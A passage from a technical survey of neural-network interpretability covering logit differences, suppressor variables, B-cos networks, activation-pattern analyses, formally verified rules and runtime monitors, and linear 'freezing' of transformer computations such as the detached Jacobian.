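We can avoid the shift problem by explaining the difference between two logits. Anything added to both cancels, and the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the predictions fully determine it. In the example, "yes" minus "no" is x₁ − 3x₂ + 3 before and after the change. A ReLU network needs no new method for this, because we can subtract one class's coefficients and constant from the other's.

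With many classes, one has to choose what to compare the winning logit with. The runner-up's logit is a natural choice if the question is why the network chose a beagle over a basset. Another option is the average of all the logits, weighted by the classes' probabilities. If those weights are held fixed, the gradient of the winning logit minus this average is the gradient of the winning class's log probability. It is also the negative of the gradient of the usual training loss, with the winning class as the label.

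*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) recommends the gradient of the probability. In preliminary tests, gradients of the log-probability gave heatmaps that mostly looked the same, as expected, since the two gradients differ only by a factor, the probability, for any one image. Both are close to zero when the network is very confident, so small irregularities can dominate them. The gradient of the difference between two logits does not have this problem.

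Böhle and colleagues came across something like a logit shift that nobody had planned. In some of their classifiers, the edges of the image made large positive contributions to every class, and the object in the middle then made negative contributions to the wrong classes. The pictures for single classes therefore highlighted the edges. After they subtracted the average logit, the pictures showed the object. (These networks scored each class separately instead of using softmax, so the shared part did affect their probabilities, but it still cancelled in a comparison between classes.)

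Comparing logits solves only the shift problem. The difference between logits still has a constant that varies between regions, and its gradient can be unrepresentative of how the network behaves over larger distances. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a very fine ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. A ripple of height 0.001 can change the slope by 10 if it oscillates fast enough.

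### When a correct coefficient misleads about the data

Even a perfectly linear model with no constant can give a misleading impression of which inputs carry information. Haufe and colleagues (2014) explained why in a paper on brain imaging, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one sensor picks up a signal of interest along with some noise, and another picks up only the noise:

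x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise

The best way to recover the signal is to compute x₁ − x₂, so the coefficients are 1 and −1. Judged by the size of its coefficient, x₂ is as important as x₁, although x₂ alone contains no information about the signal if signal and noise are independent. The contributions are misleading too. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 5, x₁ contributes 6 and x₂ contributes −5, which makes the second sensor's reading look like strong evidence against the signal.

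Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in x₁. A ReLU network can compute x₁ − x₂ exactly, and its local linear formula then has coefficients 1 and −1 in every region. These coefficients describe the network correctly, but they don't imply that x₂ is related to the quantity the network is trained to predict. For example, a reader could wrongly conclude that a brain region takes part in a task when it only shares interference with a region that does.

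To fix this, Haufe and colleagues measure how each input varies with the model's output in the data, instead of how the output varies with each input. They divide each input's covariance with the output by the output's variance. The resulting values form the pattern, which in the example is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to deep networks. Its method, PatternNet, estimates a pattern for every neuron from examples that switch the neuron on, then uses the patterns in place of the weights when working back from the output to the input.

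The pattern gives x₂ a score of 0, even though raising x₂ by 1 lowers the model's output by 1 and the model would be much worse without x₂. If signal and noise vary equally, x₁ alone can account for only half of the variation in the signal, while the two inputs together account for all of it. So the pattern is better than the coefficients for finding which inputs contain the signal, but worse for explaining how the model uses them. The pattern also depends on the data used to estimate it, so the same network can have different patterns in different populations.

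Later work suggests that the problem is widespread. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores that many popular methods give on a two-input problem of this sort, and most methods gave the suppressor a nonzero score. For *XAI-TRIS* (2024), Clark, Wilming and Haufe planted known shapes in artificial images, and popular methods often found them no better than random scores or a simple edge detector did. These tests count any nonzero score for a suppressor as a mistake, which is fair if the user wants to learn about the data but not if the user wants to know what the network computes.

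### B-cos networks

The other approach, proposed by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) in *B-cos Networks*, is to change the network so that its coefficients are easier to read. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) note in *B-cos GNNs* that an ordinary ReLU network also has exact coefficients for each input, but that nothing in its design makes them resemble the patterns it responds to.

A B-cos neuron has no bias, and its weight vector w always has length 1. Its output is

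(w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. B is a setting chosen before training, often 2. With B = 1 the neuron is an ordinary linear one.

The input (3, 4) has length 5. A B-cos neuron whose weights are (0.6, 0.8) returns 5, because its weights point in the same direction as the input. A neuron with weights (1, 0) would return 3 if it were linear, but the cosine between its weights and the input is 0.6, so with B = 2 it returns 1.8. No B-cos neuron can return more than the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only if its weights line up with the input.

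This creates what Böhle and colleagues call alignment pressure. Training raises the correct class's score, and a network of B-cos neurons can reach its maximum score only if the neurons in every layer align with their inputs. The weights therefore turn towards patterns common in the class. A larger B penalises poor alignment more and so increases the pressure.

The factor |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1) acts like a gate that can take any value from 0 to 1. Holding it fixed at its value for one input turns each layer into a matrix, and multiplying these matrices gives one coefficient per input feature. Each feature's contribution is its value times its coefficient, and because there are no biases, the contributions add up exactly to the output. Attention and normalization also become matrices if we hold the attention weights and divisors fixed.

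With B above 1 and no other nonlinearity, the factor changes with almost every change of the input, so unlike in the ReLU formula, the coefficients generally match the network only at that one input and not throughout a region. They also differ from the gradient, because they measure each input's contribution to the output and not the output's sensitivity to it. For the neuron with weights (1, 0) at (3, 4), the B-cos coefficients are 0.6 and 0, while the gradient is about 0.98 and −0.29. Raising the second input lowers the output because it turns the input vector away from the weights, but the second input's coefficient is 0.

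Alignment pressure should also reduce the suppressor problem. In a simple classification task, Böhle and colleagues kept one class the same and changed the other points. The best linear weights changed considerably, but with a high B the best weights stayed the same and pointed towards the class. However, a single B-cos neuron is probably poorly suited to using a suppressor even when this would help, because subtracting noise requires weights that do not resemble the input. With B = 2, a neuron with weights proportional to (1, −1) returns 0.5 for a signal of 1 without noise, but only 0.06 for the same signal with a noise of 5.

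To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive contribution to each class fell on that class's image. Contributions spread evenly over the grid would score 11%. They used four images for vision transformers, which raises this baseline to 25%.

| B-cos network | ImageNet accuracy | Change from the conventional version (points) | Share on the right image |
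|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% |
| ResNext-50 | 75.6% | −2.0 | 91.2% |
| ConvNext-Tiny | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 60.0% | −10.3 | 69.8% |
| Vision transformer, large | 75.1% | −0.7 | 74.0% |

Integrated gradients assigned only about 27% of the importance to the correct image for a conventional ResNet-50, and about 58% for the B-cos version. The gain is large, but the test checks only whether the explanation finds the right object, not whether it identifies the right features of that object. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also penalise an accurate explanation, because a network may take some evidence from the wrong image.

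Groß and colleagues later built B-cos networks for graphs such as molecules, where the correct explanation is sometimes known. In one data set they constructed, the class depends on which halogen atoms are attached to a carbon ring and where, so the correct explanation consists of the ring's six carbons and two halogens. Across their tests, the B-cos networks identified the known parts better than other methods, with small losses in accuracy. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies the design to image generators and reports that this lowers image quality.

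Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Arya, Rao and colleagues, in *B-cosification*, convert existing networks and then train them a little further. Maser, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once to Explain*, work on converting large pretrained vision transformers.

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models. It converted BERT, an older model that reads text but does not generate it, and two of its relatives into B-cos classifiers with B = 1.5. The conversion involved removing all the biases and some of the nonlinear functions, then training the model on the task. BERT's accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.2 points on film reviews. Additional training on unlabelled text before the task training recovered nearly half of the drop on film reviews.

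To measure faithfulness, they masked the tokens with the highest scores and recorded how many percentage points the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall indicates more faithful scores.

| Data | Best other method, ordinary BERT | Best other method, B-cos BERT | B-cos explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Film reviews | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| Hate speech | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

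The B-cos explanations did best on all three data sets. For news topics and film reviews, however, about half or more of the gain over ordinary BERT also appeared when other methods explained the B-cos model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model depending on fewer words rather than from a better explanation. Another test joined texts of different classes, like the image grid. In that test, an existing method on ordinary BERT did slightly better than B-cos for film reviews, with 71.3% against 70.3%.

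Relying on fewer words can also make a model more prejudiced. In the hate-speech test set, 49% of the examples containing the word "black" were labeled toxic. Ordinary BERT classified 53% of these examples as toxic, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 classified 57%, and a version with B = 2.5 classified 74%. The explanations make this kind of bias easier to notice, but here the change that made the model more readable also increased the bias.

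All these results come from models that classify text. In the published version of their paper, Wang and colleagues add a first exploration of converting models that generate text.

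## The on/off pattern as a description of its own

Besides determining the formula, the activation pattern is itself a description of the input, a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons the input turned on. These strings are easy to store and compare. Researchers have used them to group inputs with similar meanings and to prove what a network will do on untested inputs.

### Comparing two patterns

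Hamming distance, the number of gates that differ, is the usual measure of how far apart two patterns are. In the example network, A = (3, 1) has the pattern 1110 and B = (3, 1.8) has 1111. The input C = (3.5, 2.5), which turns off u₁, has 1101.

| Inputs | Hamming distance | Coefficients | Length of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | (1, −3) and (1, 3) | 6 |
| B and C | 1 | (1, 3) and (0, 6) | 3.2 |
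| A and C | 2 | (1, −3) and (0, 6) | 9.1 |

Patterns that differ in only a few gates tend to have similar formulas, because they share most of their paths from input to output. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, expect this to hold on average as long as no neuron has unusually large weights. A particular pair can still have dissimilar formulas, as A and B do.

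The Hamming distance counts every gate equally, although switching one gate can change the formula a lot or not at all. Comparing the coefficients directly avoids this problem but takes far more computation and storage.

### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues proposed using on/off patterns to describe what a network has learned. Researchers usually use single neurons or directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

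A different problem with using directions is that a direction keeps its meaning only over some range of sizes, and we can't determine that range from the direction alone. Black and colleagues scaled up all of a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar by the same factor. The direction stayed the same, but the network now classified the picture as a cheetah because gates in later layers had switched.

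They suggested treating a group of neighbouring activation regions with similar formulas as the basic unit. (A polytope is a flat-sided shape, hence the name.) They usually took the pattern from a run of consecutive layers instead of the whole network, so it divides up the activations entering those layers, not the original inputs. This led to three predictions.

If a direction has several meanings, it should pass through several regions that have one meaning each. To look for such regions, Black and colleagues clustered the activations of InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small, and most of the clusters had a single recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA letters. Clustering GPT-2's patterns by Hamming distance also worked, although a pattern records only whether each neuron is on and not how strongly. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a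 later layer contained phrases for groups of patients in medical trials. (Srivastava and colleagues had clustered the patterns of a small digit classifier in 2015.)

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because any network that gives similar inputs similar activations will produce sensible clusters, whether or not the regions matter. A more direct test would take one direction with several meanings and check whether the regions split it into sections with one meaning each. Black and colleagues did use a standard method to find directions, and most of those already had a single meaning across all the regions they crossed.

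The second prediction was that walls would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Images of different classes are farther apart to begin with, so Black and colleagues divided the Hamming distance between two images' patterns by the ordinary distance between their activations. In the trained InceptionV1, the walls were denser between classes. The difference was small but highly significant, and it grew in layers closer to the output but did not appear in an untrained network.

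The third prediction, about the cougar problem, was that if walls mark the limits within which a direction keeps its meaning, then scaling an activation up or down should change the predicted class where the walls are dense. This was only partly right. In every direction tested, the walls were densest about halfway between the original activation and zero. There were fewer and fewer walls as the activation was scaled up, but the predicted class often changed there too.

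The predicted class can change without the input crossing a wall. Within one region, every logit is a linear function of the scale, so a logit that rises faster than the others can overtake them. The density of walls is therefore not a general guide to where predictions change.

### Regions or directions?

Every ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, even one with random weights, so the fact that regions describe a network exactly is no evidence that they are a useful way to understand it. The comparisons with untrained networks partly answer this objection by showing that training arranges the boundaries between regions in a way that is related to meaning, but they do not show that regions work better than directions.

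A defender of directions can also accept that the network is nonlinear and claim that each layer takes meaningful directions as input and uses its nonlinearity to produce new ones. Normalization in transformers seems to support this view. Rescaling the residual stream before each layer preserves a vector's direction but could easily move the vector into a different region, which would be a problem if its meaning depended on its exact region.

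In the discussion after publication, the researchers agreed that normalization might well have this effect and said they had not thought much about it. They said the two views are compatible. For example, if every wall passes through zero, changing a vector's length never takes it across a wall, and each region is little more than a set of directions. They also argued that an explanation has to account for the nonlinearities somewhere.

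Black and colleagues concede that they are not sure the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that regions offer little if networks mostly represent things linearly. Their biggest difficulty is that clusters don't break down into parts. A photograph of a duck on a sunny day belongs to one cluster, and the method cannot separate "duck" from "sunny". They also left open how to handle attention and smooth activation functions like GELU.

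Since then, work on language models has mostly focused on directions. In sparse autoencoders and transcoders, each feature has its own direction, so "duck" and "sunny" can be separate features. Black and colleagues had expected to need such a set of directions as well as regions. They suggested looking for one in the activation patterns themselves, but there seems to have been little follow-up, and two of them, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, moved on to parameter decomposition. The list of transcoder features active on a token is still an on/off pattern, but a person can interpret many of its entries.

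### Keeping only some of the paths

The complete pattern includes neurons that count against the prediction as well as those that count for it. In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) explain a prediction with only some of the active neurons. They start with the sum over paths through the network and keep only the paths whose neurons most favour the class in question.

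Their toy example has two inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second:

p = x₂ − x₁ and q = x₁ + x₂ − 4

r = ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) + 2

y = ReLU(r) − 1

The network predicts the positive class if y is above 0. For the input (1, 4), p is 3, q is 1 and r is 4, so all three neurons are on and y is 3. The local linear formula is y = −2x₁ + 5.

The path through p, together with the 1 that the later biases add, gives x₂ − x₁ + 1, which is 4 at this input and clearly favors the positive class. The path through q gives −x₁ − x₂ + 5, which Lim and colleagues count as evidence for the negative class. It is 0 at this input, but any increase in x₂ makes it negative. They argue that the full formula conveys a mixed message because it adds two opposing pieces of evidence. Their explanation keeps only the path through p, so x₂ supports the positive class and x₁ opposes it.

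A single path is easier to understand than the full formula, but it is not exact. It gives a value of 4 when the network's output is 3. It also implies that raising x₂ by 0.5 would raise the output by 0.5, when the output would stay the same because the two paths cancel. I would not call the full formula inconsistent here, since the cancellation is part of what the network does. The single path shows only the network's evidence for the class it predicted.

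In a larger network, the method works down from the last hidden layer. It scores each neuron by how much more the neuron contributes to the target class than to the other classes, and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a fixed number per layer. It can stop partway down and use the ordinary local linear formula for the layers below.

Starting from different neurons gives different explanations of the same image. For a picture of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another an ear. When the network mistook a mantis for a prison, the path for "prison" highlighted a background that looked like bars.

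Lim and colleagues tested the method by adding pixels to a blank image in order of importance, and by deleting them from the full image in the same order. They averaged the score over each test. A good explanation should give a high average for insertion and a low one for deletion.

| Network | Test | Exact formula's contributions | Best other method | Pathwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | Insertion | 0.883 | 0.928 | 0.936 |
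| | Deletion | 0.215 | 0.168 | 0.179 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | Insertion | 0.689 | 0.762 | 0.805 |
| | Deletion | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.179 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | Insertion | 0.742 | 0.790 | 0.833 |
| | Deletion | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.239 |

Pathwise explanation always had the best insertion score. It never had the best deletion score, and on CIFAR-10 it did much worse on deletion than the exact formula's contributions. Its scores also vary with the number of layers and neurons in the path, and adjusting these settings may have helped. Still, leaving out part of the exact formula improved the insertion scores considerably. Insertion starts from a blank image, far from the region where the formula holds, so being exact at the original image doesn't help much.

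### From one pattern to a rule

A complete pattern explains very few inputs, because hardly any inputs share the same one. Fixing the states of only some neurons covers more inputs and gives a rule of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network predicts this class". In a small enough network, a computer can prove that the rule has no exceptions.

Suppose the example network answers "yes" whenever its output is above 0.5. If z₂ is off, then a₂ is 0, so u₁ = 2a₁ + 1 and u₂ = −a₁ − 1. The neuron u₁ must then be on and u₂ must be off, and the output is 2a₁ + 1, which is at least 1. So z₂ being off is enough to guarantee a "yes". This rule applies to every input with x₁ + x₂ below 2, including inputs from two activation regions with different formulas.

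Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, found such rules in two ways. One starts with the full pattern of a single input and drops gates from it, beginning with the last layer, for as long as the guarantee holds. After each step, the program Reluplex either proves that the guarantee still holds or finds an exception. The resulting region is convex but often contains very few inputs.

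The other method uses a single hidden layer. It records that layer's gates for many inputs and fits a decision tree that predicts the class by checking one gate at a time. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule, and Reluplex needs to check only the finished rule. Because the rule doesn't constrain the gates in earlier layers, it can cover many separate regions.

Their main case was a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons from ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. One rule in the fifth layer implied the advice "clear of conflict" and covered 109,417 of their 384,221 inputs. The proof took five minutes, but they had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 gates to complete it, which makes the rule so long that it is hardly a readable explanation.

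The rules were more useful as a step towards other results. For one input covered by a second-layer rule, Gopinath and colleagues looked for the smallest set of input values that would still guarantee that the rule applied. They found that with the distance and the two angles between the aircraft fixed, the network would give the same advice whatever the speed of either aircraft. The system's experts confirmed that this was correct and new to them. Unlike a coefficient of zero, this result covers large changes in speed as well as small ones.

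The fifth-layer rule also helped prove safety requirements. A direct proof that the network gives the right advice throughout one set of situations took 31 minutes. Proving that every situation in the set satisfies the rule, and that the rule guarantees the right advice, took seven minutes in total. For a larger set, the direct proof had not finished after 12 hours. The proof using the rule ran as many parallel jobs, the longest of which took just over two hours.

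### How much a rule covers

A rule that fixes fewer gates covers more inputs but is more likely to have exceptions. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) control this trade-off with a threshold in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. Their rule for each class includes every neuron, in any layer, that has the same state for at least a given share of that class's training images. A threshold of 100% includes only neurons whose state never varies across those images. Lowering the threshold adds neurons and makes the rule stricter.

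The results for the 10,000 MNIST test images show how sharp the trade-off is.

| Threshold | Images that satisfy their own digit's rule | Cases of an image satisfying another digit's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 208 |
| 99% | 78.2% | 24 |
| 95% | 29.2% | 1 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0 |

Geng and colleagues proved that, at 99%, every possible input satisfying the rule for the digit 1 is classified as a 1. The rule covers 84% of the test images of that digit, the figure they highlight, but that is the highest coverage of the ten digits. They also proved that no input can satisfy the rules of two digits at once, though both guarantees fail at 100%.

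This is a big improvement on the standard proof, which covers only small changes to a particular image. In the annual competition for such proofs, no pixel changes by more than 0.05, and any two images of the same digit differ by more than that in at least one pixel. Proofs around the training images would therefore cover none of the test images. However, a rule guarantees only what the network will answer, not that the answer is correct. A badly written 7 might satisfy the rule for 1, and the network would then be certain to misclassify it.

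The results on colour photographs were much weaker. In a CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 ReLUs, no neuron had the same state for all the training images of a class, so a threshold of 100% gave no rule. Geng and colleagues combined looser thresholds with a limit on how much the image could change. At ten times the usual limit, they succeeded in three of seven cases, and each proof ruled out only one particular wrong class.

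Some gates in these rules are unnecessary. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove gates from a rule as long as the rule can still be proved. In a two-dimensional slice of the ACAS Xu inputs, proofs for boxes around three reference points covered 4.2% of the area where the network advises a weak left turn. A rule learned from the whole area covered 26.4%, and removing its unnecessary gates raised this to 32.4%.

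Testing the gates one by one requires a proof for each. A faster method uses inputs that fool the network to guess which gates are essential, and attempts a proof only at the end. Even so, a proof was impractical for the image classifier VGG-19.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the 2019 method into a tool that can also use thresholds on a neuron's value instead of its on/off state. One example rule, for the digit 5, covers 78% of the test images of that digit, with no mistakes. Proving the rule took 15 seconds. But the rule comes from the last layer, which has one neuron per digit, so it mostly restates that the score for 5 is high and the others are lower. A rule for the digit 2, from the layer before, covers only 18%. After 20 minutes of trying to prove that rule, the tool had ruled out six of the nine other digits and run out of time on the remaining three.

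Both proofs also assume that every pixel and every neuron in the layer stays within the range seen in the training images that satisfy the rule. Rules close to the output are easier to prove and cover more, but they reveal less about how the network reached its answer.

### Monitors

Activation patterns can also be used to trigger warnings about predictions, as Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2019). Their monitor stores the patterns that a layer near the output produced for each class's training examples. When the network classifies a new input, the monitor compares the input's pattern with those stored for the predicted class and raises a warning if none is within a chosen Hamming distance.

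What the monitor flags depends heavily on the choice of layer and allowed distance. Few inputs share a complete pattern, so a monitor that required an exact match on every gate would flag almost every input. If the allowed distance is too large, it flags none. An unfamiliar pattern also doesn't prove that the network made a mistake, and the network can be wrong on an input with an ordinary pattern.

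Prophecy includes a monitor that fits a decision tree to inputs the network classified correctly and incorrectly, then labels each new prediction as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Using the tree itself, instead of searching a list of rules taken from it, cut the monitor's running time by about 70% on average.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried learning such rules for CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. They used 497 pictures of cars and trucks, 97 of which CLIP had got wrong, and 263,168 activations per picture. CLIP was right on 67% of the test pictures that satisfied the rule for correct answers. The reported precision and recall imply that it was also right on 67% of all the test pictures, so the rule was no better than guessing. They describe the rules as showing potential, which these figures don't support. With so many activations and so few pictures, a tree can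 easily find thresholds that separate the training pictures by chance.

### Guarantees in terms of the inputs

A rule about neurons is hard to read unless the reader knows what the neurons respond to. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) keeps the proof but states the rule as a space explanation, which is a formula about the inputs that guarantees a particular class. For the example network, one such formula is "x₁ is greater than x₂, and x₂ is below 1.25". Every input that satisfies it gets a "yes", including A and some inputs in a different activation region.

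The method starts from a single input with every value fixed. For A, the statements "x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1" and "the network's output is no" contradict each other. A solver proves the contradiction, and a technique called Craig interpolation extracts a weaker statement about the input values from the proof. The explanation is this weaker statement, which is true of A and still contradicts "the network's output is no". It can relate input values to each other, as "x₁ is greater than x₂" does, while earlier methods with similar guarantees gave each value a separate range.

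Labbaf and colleagues tested this on a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 medical measurements. Computing an explanation took 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.53 seconds for separate ranges. But the explanation contained 51 inequalities on average, compared with about nine for the ranges. Removing all the unnecessary inequalities left between four and 26, depending on the version of the method, and took between 3 and 17 seconds.

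Each kind of explanation usually covered some inputs that the other missed, so neither was more general. Starting the interpolation from the ranges instead of a single input always enlarged them, but it produced even longer formulas, with about 64 inequalities.

Fixing all but two of the inputs and plotting the result makes the formulas easier to read. In one plot, the predicted risk was high for older patients with lower blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues remark that some of these relations resemble real-world phenomena, but doctors generally regard high blood pressure as the danger. The proof guarantees only that the network behaves this way, so it doesn't show that the relation holds in patients.

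The method calls the solver only once per explanation, so larger inputs slow it down much less than a method that checks each input separately. Adding layers is a bigger problem. In tests with one to four hidden layers of 50 neurons, its running time rose faster than the competing method's, because the solver has no special techniques for neural networks. For a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 200 neurons, an explanation took about ten seconds and usually had 209 inequalities. Attempts to shorten these explanations ran out of time.

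## Transformers: freezing the parts that are not linear

Most language models have no linear regions. Their MLP layers usually have smooth activation functions, whose slope changes with the pre-activation. A transformer with ReLU neurons would still have activation regions, but its output would be nonlinear within each region because its attention weights and normalization divisors would change with the input.

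We can still write a linear formula that reproduces a transformer's output for a single input. As with a ReLU network, we record the quantities that made the computation nonlinear and derive the formula with them held constant, which researchers call freezing. The formula is exact at that input but, unlike a ReLU network's, not in a region around it.

### Soft gates

Swish, the activation function in the Qwen 3 language models, multiplies a pre-activation by its sigmoid:

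Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid is a soft gate. It is close to 0 when z is very negative, 0.5 when z is zero, and close to 1 when z is large. GELU also multiplies z by a soft gate, with a slightly different curve. Balestriero and Baraniuk connected soft gates to ReLU in 2018 using probability. A ReLU applies one of two linear pieces, z or 0. Swish averages the two pieces, using the sigmoid as the probability of z.

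Suppose z is −2. The gate is 0.119 and the output is −0.238, so freezing the gate gives the formula 0.119z, which is exact at −2. If z rises to −1.5, the formula predicts that the output will rise to −0.179, but it actually falls to −0.274. The true slope explains why:

slope of Swish at −2 = gate + z × (slope of gate) = 0.119 − 2 × 0.105 = −0.091

Freezing keeps only the first term, which here has the wrong sign. A ReLU's gate is constant on either side of zero, so the second term vanishes there and the frozen coefficient equals the gradient. With a soft gate, the coefficient that reproduces the output differs from the one that predicts the effect of a small change.

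### Freezing each component

The table shows what to freeze in each part of a transformer. A star marks a value recorded while running the model on the input in question.

| Component | What the model computes | Frozen version |
|---|---|---|
| Swish | z × sigmoid(z) | z × sigmoid(z\*) |
| SwiGLU | Swish(Wx) × Zx | Swish(Wx\*) × Zx |
| RMSNorm | x / rms(x) | x / rms(x\*) |
| Attention | softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V | softmax(Q\*K\*ᵀ/√d) V |

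SwiGLU, used in Meta's Llama 3 models, computes two sets of weighted sums, applies Swish to one set, and multiplies the two sets entry by entry. In RMSNorm, rms is the root mean square of the vector's entries. In attention, the queries Q, keys K and values V are each a fixed matrix times the residual stream, and d is the length of each query. The softmax produces the attention weights. Once these weights are frozen, the output is a fixed mixture of the values, which are linear in the input.

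Frozen RMSNorm responds differently from the original when the input changes. The vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, so RMSNorm divides by 3.54 and returns about (0.85, 1.13). The version frozen at this input multiplies every input by 1/3.54. If the input doubles, the frozen output doubles, while the real output stays the same.

In code, freezing a quantity means detaching it from the gradient. The model's output stays the same, but the backward pass treats the quantity as a constant.

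### One matrix per token

The method comes from work on removing noise from images. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019), Mohan and colleagues trained ReLU networks without biases, so the local linear formula had no constant and the denoised image was the Jacobian times the noisy one. Each row of the Jacobian contains the weights the network uses to average noisy pixels into one denoised pixel. These weights adapted to the image, averaging over smooth areas without blurring across edges. The networks also had normalization layers, and Mohan and colleagues detached the variance in them.

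Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extended this to language models by detaching the soft gates and attention weights as well. The result is a formula with one matrix per token:

output = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the embeddings of the input tokens, and the output is the final vector that the model converts into logits. Golden calls the matrices the detached Jacobian. Each matrix depends on the whole text but multiplies only its own token's embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding has 3,072 entries, so each matrix has about 9.4 million entries.

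Golden tested this on six families of open models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with compressed weights. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit. In a later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden used 64-bit arithmetic on models of up to 14 billion parameters and got the error below 10⁻¹³. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, so it comes from rounding. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input gave a result far from the model's output.

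As with OpenBox, the algebra guarantees that the matrix reproduces the model's output, but other matrices would reproduce it just as well. Take a SwiGLU neuron with Swish(Wx) = 2 and Zx = 3, whose output is 6. Golden freezes the first factor, which gives 2 × Zx and credits the whole 6 to whatever produced Zx. Freezing Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish instead would give a formula that also returns 6 but credits whatever produced Wx. Both formulas are exact, so exactness is not a reason to prefer either one. Attention involves the same choice, and the usual approach is to freeze the attention weights, which gives all the credit to the information a head copies and none to whatever made the head attend there.

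The formula also doesn't describe how the model behaves near the input. Golden acknowledges that the matrices change drastically a short distance away, and the later version of the paper calls the mapping "pointwise" linear instead of "locally" linear. Golden argues that this matters little for language models because their inputs are always whole tokens, never points in between. But changing one word of the prompt moves the input to a different point, which needs a new set of matrices, so we can't use the detached Jacobian to work out what the model would have done with another word.

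Describing how the output responds to change requires a model fitted for that purpose. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) fits a linear model with only 32 dimensions to GPT-2-large. On tasks such as detecting toxicity and irony, the linear model reproduces almost perfectly how sensitive the final output is to vectors added at each layer. It is not designed to reproduce the full computation for one text.

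### What the matrices contain

A person can't read 9.4 million numbers per token, so Golden breaks each matrix down with a singular value decomposition, which expresses the matrix as a sum of simple steps. Each step measures how far the embedding points in one direction, multiplies the result by a strength called the singular value, and adds the product to the output along another direction. One can then look for the tokens that best match each direction.

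Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most" after "The bridge out of Marin is the". The strongest output directions match plausible next words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions match "bridge", "Marin" and "is", as well as some words with no clear connection to the text. Golden also computed the matrices up to each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, the words from the early layers were unintelligible. By layer 25 they were about bridges and exits, and in the last layer they included "span", "deck" and "coast".

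A few steps dominate each matrix. Golden measures this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. The stable rank is 1 if the matrix has only one step. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank for the first token averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden concludes that a few steps are enough to approximate the whole computation.

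A low stable rank does not by itself show that a few singular directions produce most of the output. A matrix with singular values of 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01, but if the embedding's component along the second direction is ten times its component along the first, both directions contribute equally to the output. A direct test would drop the directions with small singular values and check whether the prediction changes.

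Golden also used the matrices to steer models. Golden mixed the matrix from a middle layer for "The Golden Gate" into Llama 3.1 8B's processing of a sentence about visiting Arizona, and the model wrote about hiking the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. However, a matrix dominated by one step produces output in nearly the same direction whatever it multiplies, so the method may work much like the standard technique of adding a fixed vector for the concept. These were pilot results with one example per model.

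### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs represent the intermediate steps of the computation as transcoder features and freeze only the nonlinear operations between those features. A matrix that maps the input directly to the output omits all of these steps.

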